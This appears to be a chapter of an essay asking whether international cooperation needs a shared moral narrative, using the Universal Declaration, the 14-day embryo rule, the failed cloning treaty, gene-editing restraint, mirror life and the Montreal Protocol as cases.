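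Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, later distinguished two forms of such agreement. People may agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", while disagreeing about what it covers, or they may agree on particular practices while disagreeing about the theory behind them.

The philosopher John Rawls required more than agreement on a text. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies accept the same political conception of justice, a set of moral principles for a society's main institutions. Rawls explains in *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus* (1989) that this conception does not presuppose any of their doctrines. Each person supports it for reasons from their own doctrine, and all can appeal to it when they argue in public.

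Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, contrasts such a consensus with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that rests only on self-interest or group interest. He considers a modus vivendi unstable because it depends on a lucky combination of circumstances. This objection applies directly to the interest-based bargain. Reciprocity partly answers the objection, since it can hold selfish states to a bargain year after year, but Rawls is right that the bargain may end if the payoffs change.

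Suppose a Catholic, a Marxist and a general agree to ban the torture of prisoners. If the Catholic and the Marxist sign the ban and leave their reasons out of it, they have an incompletely theorized agreement. If they also agree that a state owes every person equal respect, the Catholic because of God and the Marxist because of human solidarity, and both derive the ban from that principle, they have an overlapping consensus. The general signs only because the enemy is holding some of his soldiers, so for him the ban is a modus vivendi.

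Suppose someone asks whether keeping prisoners awake for a week counts as torture. If the Catholic and the Marxist have only an incompletely theorized agreement, they have no common principle for deciding. An overlapping consensus gives them one, though they may still argue about what it implies. The general wants to know what the enemy is doing to his men, and he may lose interest in the ban once they are home.

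The Declaration fits Sunstein's account better than Rawls's. It mostly fits the first of Sunstein's two forms, agreement on abstract phrases. Rawls was writing about citizens of a constitutional democracy, who live under common institutions for generations. In the Assembly, Yugoslavia rejected the text's individualism outright, and Egypt supported the text but kept exceptions that followed from its religious law. One could still argue, in favor of Rawls's account, that equal human dignity worked as a shared political principle.

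### Where the disagreement went

Maritain's formula covers disagreement about the reasons for a text, but an abstract text can also hide disagreement about what it requires. The Egyptian delegate said that his government approved without reservation of freedom of thought, conscience and religion. He had difficulty with the next few words, which said that this freedom includes changing one's religion. If the article had stopped at the general phrase, Egypt and France would have seemed to agree completely.

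This sort of disagreement tends to return when the words start to have consequences. Governments took until 1966 to turn the Declaration into binding treaties, and they produced two, one for civil and political rights and another for economic, social and cultural rights. The Yugoslav delegate had complained about the balance between those two groups of rights. The treaty on civil and political rights also replaced the explicit right to "change" religion with a freedom "to have or to adopt" one.

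Some philosophers see a more basic problem. Alasdair MacIntyre, who regarded human rights as fictions, mocked the UN for giving no good reasons for its assertions. A related worry is that people who justify "freedom" in incompatible ways may mean different things by it, in which case they agree only on the word.

Some defenders of human rights have replied by making a more modest claim. *Neither Relative nor Universal* (2008), a critical response to the political scientist Jack Donnelly, describes his position as one of strong agreement on the concepts of human rights and weaker agreement on how to interpret and implement them. Others welcome the room for interpretation. Hoover, in *Rereading the UDHR*, favours a reading that emphasises the variety of rights claims, because social movements can use rights to challenge authorities with previously unrecognised demands.

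Both replies are reasonable for human rights, but they would reassure much less in a weapons treaty. If one side thinks a missile is forbidden and the other thinks it is allowed, the second side will build it and the first will call that cheating. Sunstein's other form of agreement, on particulars, looks more useful here. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on where not to test without resolving their differences over capitalism, God or the purpose of the state. Bioethics committees also sometimes agree on cases while disagreeing on principles.

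### A promise that bound nobody

The Declaration was a resolution and imposed no legal duties on the governments that voted for it. Shortly before the vote, New Zealand's delegation warned that the UN would not have met its obligations until it adopted a covenant and effective means of implementation (United Nations, *Hundred and Eighty-Second Plenary Meeting*, 1948). Because a yes vote committed a government to little, the 48 yes votes are weak evidence that those governments would have accepted real constraints.

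Still, governments must have expected a yes vote to have some consequences. Otherwise, South Africa could have voted yes and carried on with apartheid, and the Soviet Union would have had no reason to amend nearly every article. The eight governments that abstained apparently thought the words might be used against them one day. That they abstained rather than voting no suggests that open opposition had consequences too.

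The case therefore refutes one version of the necessity claim, that nations must share a worldview before they can agree on a common moral text. Forty-eight governments with very different religions and political systems adopted such a text within a year after the commission refused to circulate UNESCO's report. The case does not show that they could have agreed without any shared moral narrative, because revulsion at the war was already widespread and the preamble drew on it.

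The Declaration also does not refute the necessity claim about dangerous technologies. The communist governments, whose worldview was furthest from the Western one, mostly abstained. And a state that ignored the Declaration gained no military advantage over one that respected it, so states did not face the central temptation of the weapons game, which is to build while the other side holds back. A proper test needs a case where governments with hostile worldviews accepted binding limits on something they badly wanted.

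## Drawing a line in research: embryos, cloning and gene editing

Unlike the Universal Declaration, limits on biological research can be legally binding, and a scientist who breaks them may lose a licence or go to prison. Yet the people who write these limits often disagree about the moral status of the human embryo, or how much protection it deserves. Some regard it as a person from fertilisation, others as a cluster of cells, and many as something in between. Experiments can't settle that question, so committees have had to write rules without an answer.

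### Agreement on cases

In 1974 the US Congress set up a national commission on research ethics, largely in response to well-publicised abuses of people in experiments. The commission is best known for the Belmont Report (1979), which set out general principles for research on human beings. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Albert Jonsen, one of the commission's eleven members, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked for it, report that commissioners with very different outlooks could usually agree about particular kinds of research, but not on their reasons. Sunstein would later call this an incompletely theorized agreement. Jonsen and Toulmin thought the general principles had not produced it.

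Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that moral knowledge rests mainly on clear examples of right and wrong, and that people judge harder cases by comparing them with those examples. They were defending this method, known by the old name of casuistry, so the story was convenient for their argument. The commissioners did eventually sign a set of principles. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who helped draft the Belmont Report, defends starting from principles, though he describes them as "relatively general norms of conduct". People with quite different theories can accept a norm as general as respect for persons.

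The commission's main practical proposal also favoured judging individual cases. The National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse* explains that the commission recommended review boards, which judge one study at a time, to make sure that researchers protect their subjects. But the commissioners were all Americans advising a single government that could turn their recommendations into regulations, and diplomats have no such government above them.

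### Fourteen days

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), which produced its first baby in 1978, meant that laboratories now held human embryos. The British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow, and in 1984 the committee recommended letting scientists study embryos for up to 14 days. An American advisory board had already proposed the same limit. *The 14-day rule for embryo research*, from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, traces the rule to both reports.

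The number has some basis in biology. At around two weeks the primitive streak appears, a band of cells that marks the future body's head-to-tail axis. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people argued that no individual yet existed. In a passage that CMDA, an American association of Christian doctors and dentists, reproduces, Warnock explained that her committee disagreed only about the value of human life at its earliest stage. The law therefore had to define "very early", and she thought having a limit in days mattered more than which day it was. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* records that she said in 2017 the committee might have picked a slightly different number.

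She argued for a number on practical grounds, saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*). A law against research on embryos "that have become individuals" would have restarted the dispute at every inspection. But an inspector who thinks all embryo research is murder and a scientist who thinks it is harmless will agree on whether an embryo is 15 days old.

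Parliament adopted the limit in 1990. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that the statute forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, but treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, not counting time in storage. The law still includes the biological reason for the limit, but the day count determines when it applies.

Calling this a compromise is a little generous. Parliament chose between prohibiting all embryo research and permitting some of it, and people who believed that life is sacred from fertilisation lost. They got a limit on the research and a regulator, but research that destroys embryos continued. They had to abide by the decision because Parliament's laws also bind those who oppose them.

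For decades the limit also forbade something that nobody could do, which must have helped it to spread. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Studying early human development* reports that only a few studies have kept embryos alive for as long as 12 or 13 days. At least a dozen countries wrote the limit into law, and American scientists followed it as a guideline without any federal statute. Germany did not need it because it prohibited destructive embryo research altogether. The limit spread among countries that had already decided to permit some research, but it did little to reconcile them with countries that had not.

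Pressure to change the rule grew once scientists could grow embryos for nearly 14 days. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work, leaving such projects to case-by-case review where national law allows them. British law did not change. *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (Devaney, November 2025) still described the rule as "a strict legal bar", although Devaney chairs a Nuffield Council group that is reconsidering it.

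Some bioethicists now want a 28-day limit. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, a law review article, tentatively supports 35 days. It proposes that regulators consider mainly whether scientists could use aborted or miscarried embryos for the same research, rather than what an embryo is like at each stage. Warnock's candour about the number makes a change easier to defend, since 28 is as easy to count to as 14. But people who accepted the limit as a ceiling have reason to feel cheated if it moves as soon as it starts to restrict research. Counting days also doesn't work for embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells, because they have no date of fertilisation.

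### The cloning treaty that failed

Reproductive cloning means making an embryo with the genes of an existing person and bringing it to birth. Therapeutic cloning starts the same way, but researchers then destroy the embryo by taking its stem cells, which they hope to use to treat disease. Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, and in 2001 France and Germany asked the UN for a treaty against it.

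Costa Rica and the United States wanted to ban both reproductive and therapeutic cloning. They thought it wrong to create a human life in order to destroy it, and a treaty against cloned babies alone would not have stopped that. A rival draft from Belgium let each state decide about therapeutic cloning. In 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to put off the decision. A year later it gave up on a treaty and settled for a declaration.

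Governments could not agree on that either. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) reports a committee vote of 71 to 35 in February, with 43 abstentions. The official record of the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) lists 84 votes in favour, 34 against and 37 abstentions on 8 March. Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning* adds that 36 states were absent. Fewer than half of the UN's members therefore supported the declaration, which was non-binding.

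The declaration asked governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human ..." and the protection of human life. This could mean that all cloning is incompatible and should be banned, or that states should ban only the forms that are incompatible. Russia voted yes and hoped that states would still allow therapeutic cloning. Britain voted no because others could read the text as a total ban. South Korea's delegate complained that "human life" meant different things in different countries, cultures and religions. Vague wording had made it easier for governments to agree in 1948, but by 2005 several of them had research programmes that a total ban might threaten. Japan, for example, had decided in July 2004 to let scientists create cloned embryos under strict conditions.

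Governments also did not always vote according to their views on embryos. Norway prohibited both kinds of cloning at home but voted no because it saw no merit in a non-binding declaration. Germany voted yes, but its delegate said this was "not a day to celebrate".

The cloning negotiations are one of the best counterexamples to the claim that a shared moral narrative is enough to produce cooperation. Singapore's delegate told the committee that states were unanimous in finding reproductive cloning abhorrent, and speakers on both sides said much the same, yet they produced no treaty. Defenders of shared narratives could reply that governments condemned reproductive cloning without sharing a narrative about why it was wrong. Nigeria held that cloning violated the sanctity of life even in the laboratory, while Britain objected only to bringing a clone to birth. That reply is fair, but if near-unanimous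 moral condemnation doesn't count as a shared narrative, very few international problems will ever have one.

The demand to settle the principle caused much of the trouble, because it tied a question on which governments agreed to one on which they disagreed. A majority at the UN could not impose its answer on the minority, as a majority in Westminster could. Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* quotes a British minister saying that the declaration would make no difference to research in his country.

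### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the change passes to later generations. Hospitals already use gene therapies that alter a patient's own cells, but the patient's children don't inherit those changes.

Europe had a treaty on changing the human genome before modern gene-editing tools existed. The Oviedo Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1997, allows such changes only for "preventive, diagnostic, or therapeutic" purposes (quoted in Hildt 2016, *Human Germline Interventions*) and prohibits any attempt to alter the genes of descendants. About thirty states have ratified it. Britain and Germany agreed with the ban on heritable changes, and both prohibit heritable editing at home, but they never signed because of other articles. The British thought the convention too strict on embryo research, while German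 critics thought it too lax about research on people who cannot consent.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for illegal medical practice, and in 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos. But the organisers of the international summit where He presented his work objected largely that he had acted too early. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* records that they judged the risks too great for clinical trials but said it was time to define a responsible "pathway" towards them.

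Two years later, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the policies of 106 countries. Its counts, and some detail from the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, show the same division as the cloning debate.

| Policy | Pregnancy with an edited embryo | Laboratory research only |
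|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear, silent or no policy | 31 | 72 |

Darnovsky took the numbers as a sign that a global agreement "could be within reach". They are a little weaker as evidence than they look, because the survey counted guidelines as well as laws. The legal scholar Gary Marchant expects countries to diverge once somebody shows that editing is safe. His forecast seems the better one if much of the present agreement is about safety.

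In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists the measures they wanted, including stronger laws, no funding or academic credit for offenders, and restricted access to equipment and materials. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after reports of companies trying to make the practice normal. Smith and Hunt made the case again in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026), citing the lack of medical need, unproven safety and unsettled ethical questions. The three organisations also have interests of their own to protect, because the Alliance represents more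 than 400 companies and institutions, and the declaration warns that premature editing could damage the credibility of genomic medicine as a whole.

### Why no clinic sells it yet

A few small companies hope to make gene-edited babies. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her plans for what became Manhattan Genomics, the first firm to announce this goal publicly. It closed in March 2026, and Tie founded another, Origin Genomics. Two more start-ups, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, have similar ambitions. In *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, Stein (2026) reported in September that Origin Genomics was still testing its technology on cells and trying to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

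The tools are improving too. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes work on human embryos with base editing, which rewrites DNA without cutting through both strands. A report listed by ISCT (2026) found that base editing repaired some mutations and created others. Restraint therefore means giving up more than before, while the moral arguments stay much the same, so this is a useful test of what has sustained the norm.

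Shared belief is a weaker support than the outcry over He suggests. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2020 Pew survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. But in 16 of those countries, majorities also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so people's answers depended heavily on the question. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes researchers who favour a more liberal approach but are too timid to say so in public, probably with He's prison sentence in mind. If many researchers are in this position, part of the apparent consensus comes from fear of punishment.

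Professional sanctions have some force because the companies need tools and respectable scientists. The Broad Institute, which licenses the newest editing techniques, forbids licensees to use them on the human germline. But Preventive's website lists a co-inventor of one of those techniques among its advisers.

National law looks stronger, at least in the United States. For about a decade, Congress has used a rider in its yearly spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial involving edited embryos. The companies treat this as a serious obstacle. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise the rider, and Preventive reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026) says that Tie hopes to use state "Right to Try"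 laws to get around the federal prohibition, although her company's launch statement promised to comply with federal rules.

American law doesn't explain why clinics elsewhere haven't started. In 31 of the countries that Baylis and colleagues surveyed, nothing clearly forbade it. A related technique, "three-person IVF", adds a donor's mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) to an embryo. It is also prohibited in the United States, but fertility businesses now routinely offer it in countries without regulation, according to a November 2026 summary on the Center for Genetics and Society's website. The comparison is imperfect because Britain licenses three-person IVF for some families, which makes it more respectable. But it suggests that clinics will take advantage of gaps in national laws once they have a service to sell.

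Embryo editing has had very little commercial value. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened and a healthy one implanted. Editing adds a benefit mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease, and Undark cites an estimate, based on 19 disorders, that this applies to fewer than a dozen American births a year. The technique is also unreliable. An edit may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and doctors can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo.

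Low medical demand and poor technology probably explain most of the restraint so far, and national law probably matters more as the technology improves. The low demand and poor technology may not last. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biologist Max Berry argued that editing embryos had little medical benefit and that its real purpose was enhancement, such as having "a smarter baby". Experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence much, because so many genes influence it, but parents might pay for editing anyway.

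### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, describes a December 2024 warning by 38 scientists that such organisms could endanger life on Earth. Immune systems might not recognise them, and the microbes and viruses that control ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack them.

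The debate over mirror life does not involve embryos. A mirror organism would endanger even the country that built it, so a government has little to gain from building one while others hold back. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with the judgement in the title. Scientists who share no religion or philosophy can reach this conclusion because they make the same prediction about infection.

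They still have to decide where research should stop. Mirror molecules may lead to better medicines, which a ban on the whole field could prevent. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want a ban on work towards mirror organisms, or at least heavy restrictions. One possible stopping point is the mirror ribosome, a machine for making mirror proteins that would be useful in drug research but also a large step towards a living mirror cell. The ban on biological weapons would cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, but it was not written for one made out of curiosity. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror life. This could help to enforce a ban, although it would only find a mirror bacterium after somebody had made one.

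## Making it pay to join: the ozone treaty

Governments would give up little by banning mirror bacteria, but whole industries depended on CFCs. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) cites an estimate that American equipment worth more than $128 billion relied on them in 1987. Every member of the United Nations has nevertheless joined the Montreal Protocol, and by November 2026 the world had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The treaty is probably the best evidence for the view that cooperation depends on payoffs.

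### The terms

The 1987 text covered five CFCs and three halons, which are gases used mainly in fire extinguishers. Rich countries promised to halve their CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 and to freeze their halons. The 50 per cent cut was a compromise between the United States, which had proposed 95 per cent, and the European Community, which had wanted only a freeze.

The treaty limits both production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 50 therefore consumes 70. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty. If all 50 tonnes went to outsiders, the same country's consumption would count as 120, so exporters had a strong reason to get their customers to join.

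Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten extra years to make the cuts but had to reach the same limits.

The treaty also restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the main CFCs and halons from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them by 1993. A further ban covered products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The treaty also provided for a possible ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing any, which could have included many electronics. Members dropped that idea in 1993 because checking would have cost too much. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it was keeping to the treaty's limits.

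In 1990 the members agreed in London to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs that developing countries incur by complying. It started with $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Rich and developing countries each have seven seats on its executive committee, and a vote needs a two-thirds majority in each group.

Members can speed up the cuts without negotiating a new treaty, because an agreed "adjustment" to the timetable for a listed chemical binds all of them after six months. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By 1992 members had replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with an almost complete phase-out in rich countries by the end of 1995. Dutch and American researchers cited by the OECD estimated that skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 with no limits, double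 under the 1987 terms, and rise by about 10 per cent under the 1992 terms, peaking around 2060. The original bargain was too weak, and much of the treaty's success comes from the procedure for improving it.

### What the United States stood to gain

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein explains the American push for a treaty largely by the country's own costs and benefits. He reproduces a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimate from the time, in billions of 1985 dollars.

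| | All countries follow the treaty | The United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits to the United States** | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| **Costs to the United States** | 21 | 21 |
| **Net benefits** | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The benefits came mainly from better health. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody limited CFCs.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the worst result for a country is to hold back alone. These figures rule that out, because the United States would have been $1,352 billion better off cutting CFCs alone than if nobody acted. The estimate doesn't cover the case where other countries cut their CFCs and the United States doesn't. But American cuts cost only $21 billion, so even if other countries were already cutting, they would have paid for themselves by producing 0.6 per cent of the treaty's benefits. Their share was probably larger,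 since American industry used about a third of the world's CFCs.

The United States still needed a treaty because other countries' emissions were likely to grow. In the projections that Sunstein reports, the ozone layer would shrink by 50 per cent by 2100 with no controls, by 49 per cent if only the United States cut its emissions, and by 1.2 per cent under the treaty. Other countries' participation was worth another $2,202 billion to Americans. The Multilateral Fund's entire first budget was $240 million, so the United States had good reason to help pay for it.

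Sunstein has some evidence that the calculation mattered, though he does not claim that every official worked from these figures, and he allows that the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good. The Reagan administration was split between the EPA and a sceptical budget office until the president's Council of Economic Advisers produced its own study, which also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs. Sunstein thinks people outside the administration made a rougher version of the same judgement, since skin cancer was frightening and giving up CFCs looked cheap.

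### The companies

DuPont at first dismissed the threat from CFCs as speculation. In 1986 it supported an international freeze and said that substitutes could be on the market within five years, given the right incentives. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that the patents on CFCs had run out and the chemicals no longer earned DuPont much, so it could hope to earn more from substitutes. Europeans suspected that American producers had secretly developed them.

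The industry was less willing than this suggests. DuPont had supported a freeze, but the treaty required a 50 per cent cut. Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the EPA, told Inside Climate News that companies opposed the deal until it was signed and were "flabbergasted" when it went through. At an event he hosted in Montreal just before the signing, they had hardly any alternatives to show. Once they knew the rules were coming, they found many more than they had expected. If he is right, the treaty created part of the commercial interest that people now use to explain it.

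Britain had different incentives. CFC exports earned it foreign currency, and the government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers. Britain, France and Italy led the European Community in arguing for delay, and Europeans accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". British and American officials could read the same papers on skin cancer, so the commercial difference probably explains much of the disagreement, though not all of it, because the European public also cared less about ozone. By 1990 ICI had realised that it too could sell substitutes. The Community was by then convinced of the danger and wanted to end CFC production and use by 2000.

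### Tipping the hold-outs

Developing countries had less to gain from the treaty. Skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, and many millions of families in poorer countries would soon be able to afford a refrigerator, which at the time used CFCs. India and China argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population were responsible for over 90 per cent of its CFCs. Since they had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people, they could have undone everyone else's cuts by freely expanding their own use. Both said they would join only if they received enough money. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the London meeting, although the treaty already included the trade bans and the ten-year delay.

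An example with invented numbers shows how a trade ban reaches the tipping point that Barrett describes. Each of eleven countries earns 1 from trade with every other country on its side of the ban, and joining the treaty costs 4. The ozone layer protects both members and non-members, so this protection doesn't affect a country's choice to join.

| Other countries already in | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
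|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 |

When the treaty has few members, the ban discourages joining, because a country that joins gives up most of its trade. Suppose six countries have joined for reasons of their own, as the United States did. Each hold-out gets 2 by joining and 4 by staying out, so no more join. If a fund then covers the full cost of joining for two hold-outs, the seventh member gets 6 by joining instead of 4 by staying out, and the eighth gets 7 instead of 3. The ninth country then joins without payment, because it gets 4 by joining and only 2 by staying out. The last two gain even more by joining. Without the ban, a hold-out would keep all its trade and avoid the cost of joining, however many others had joined.

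The OECD's history of the treaty fits this pattern. The Fund brought in India and China, and the trade bans then made joining the best choice for practically everyone else. The clearest case is South Korea, which could probably have made all the CFCs it needed and expected the switch to cost much more than the Fund would pay. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992, as did India, which had been planning to make more CFCs. The OECD adds that countries had other reasons, such as public concern and access to new technology, and that nobody can separate their effects.

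The threat also had to be believable. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that it was, because the ban stopped CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty, so members gained by enforcing it. Ordinary trade deals seem to have added to the pressure. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, found that countries with more regional trade agreements ratified the ozone treaty's amendments sooner, especially if the agreements had clauses on ozone.

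### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which rich countries promised to limit their greenhouse gases, had at least as strong a moral story behind it as the ozone treaty. The UN General Assembly had called climate change a "common concern of mankind". Rich countries had caused most of the problem, and poor ones had the most to fear from it. But Sunstein, using figures from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, puts the treaty's benefits to the United States at $12 billion and its costs at $325 billion, in 1990 dollars. By the same figures, acting alone would have cost the country just as much and brought it no benefit. Other estimates of the cost ran both higher and lower. Months before the final negotiations, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any deal that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries.

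Developing countries made much the same argument about responsibility in both negotiations. Montreal gave them money and more time but eventually required the same cuts from them as from other countries, while Kyoto required no cuts from them. That is one reason Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to prevent only 0.03°C of warming by 2100, which left everybody else with little to gain.

Many countries that accepted limits under Kyoto promised little or did not keep their promises. Russia agreed not to exceed its 1990 emissions after economic collapse had already cut them by 30 per cent. Canada promised a 6 per cent cut, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above the target. Barrett points out that the main penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period. A country could escape this by insisting on an easier target before agreeing to take part again.

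The political scientist Jessica Green blames failed climate talks mostly on lobbying by fossil fuel companies. Her explanation also rests on interests, but those of firms within a country. DuPont could sell the replacement for its own product, whereas oil companies may have no particular advantage in solar or wind power.

### Moral choices inside the figures

Constructivists, who hold that ideas shape what states want, have a good reply. The American estimates counted benefits as far ahead as 2165, so they depended heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. A benefit of $100 a century from now is worth about $14 today at a rate of 2 per cent, but only 76 cents at 5 per cent. The ozone analysis used a relatively low rate, and Sunstein concedes that this suggests some altruism towards future generations.

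Acting on ozone could still have been worthwhile, though, even if people had cared much less about future generations. Raising the discount rate from 2 to 5 per cent makes a benefit a century away about 18 times smaller. If all the benefits of acting alone shrank by that much, they would still come to $76 billion, against costs of $21 billion. Benefits in the 2100s would shrink by more, and earlier ones by less.

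The discount rate is a bigger problem for the comparison with Kyoto. Sunstein acknowledges that a lower rate would dramatically raise the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. Kyoto's benefits would have had to be 27 times larger to cover the American costs, and a lower rate alone seems unlikely to raise them that much, because the treaty did so little about warming. Still, part of the gap between $3,575 billion and $12 billion may reflect how much weight the analysts gave to people not yet born.

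Fear of skin cancer also helped make the benefits look large. Sunstein thinks people found the danger easy to picture, partly because it threatened pleasures such as sunbathing. But concern for the future and fear of cancer were not a moral narrative that all the members shared. The future people in the American analysis were Americans, and skin cancer mattered less in India. The treaty worked even though some governments mainly wanted to prevent cancer and others mainly wanted money and market access.

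Fairness is a better candidate for a shared moral idea. In the example with eleven countries, the cheapest way to complete the treaty is to pay two of them and let the trade ban bring in the rest. The real Fund is open to developing countries in general, including small ones with little bargaining power. In a shorter version of his article, Sunstein writes that judgements about moral responsibility and ability to pay played a serious role in parts of the treaty. But governments may also have found it easier to agree on a general rule than on which countries to pay.

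In a comment on that version, Daniel Magraw objects that governments may act on climate for reasons beyond costs and benefits. California gives him some support. In 2006 the state adopted costly limits on greenhouse gases that could do practically nothing about warming by themselves, a decision Sunstein treats as a puzzle.

### Cheating on CFC-11

When a country breaks the ozone treaty, the other members follow a procedure that Lundberg and colleagues describe. They concentrate on helping the country back into compliance and suspend its rights and privileges only in extreme cases.

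The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. All countries were supposed to stop producing it by 2010, but in 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising for several years. Lundberg and colleagues cite a 2019 study as evidence that China had increased its production and use of the gas in violation of the treaty. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had detected the gas. China inspected foam factories and shut down illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

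The Chinese government had accepted the treaty long before, but manufacturers still used a banned chemical to save money. Other members did not impose trade sanctions, so the trade ban explains little of the correction. Beijing may have acted to protect its reputation or its standing with the Fund, or because the factories were breaking Chinese law as well.

### Kigali and the treaty today

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the replacements for CFCs now common in refrigerators and air conditioners, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol covered them along with carbon dioxide. In 2008 Barrett suggested that a separate agreement modelled on Montreal might control such industrial gases better. In October 2016 the members of the ozone treaty adopted one for HFCs in Kigali, Rwanda.

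The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes how countries will cut HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent from their baselines. Rich countries started in 2019 and most developing countries in 2024, and the rest will start in 2028. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. The amendment should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. By mid-November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

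Kigali is a useful comparison with Kyoto because the moral story about warming was much the same in both, but the incentives were different. Kigali came with a working fund, staggered deadlines and companies that already had replacements to sell. The chemical industry and Republican senators even pressed the first Trump administration to join. But HFCs are far easier to give up than coal and oil, so Kigali's success does not show that the same design would work for carbon dioxide.

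The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The 2025 hole over Antarctica was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). The UN's weather agency, the WMO, expects ozone to return to 1980 levels in about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to its *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. A loophole in the treaty is slowing the recovery. It exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because governments assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) links the delay to continuing industrial emissions.

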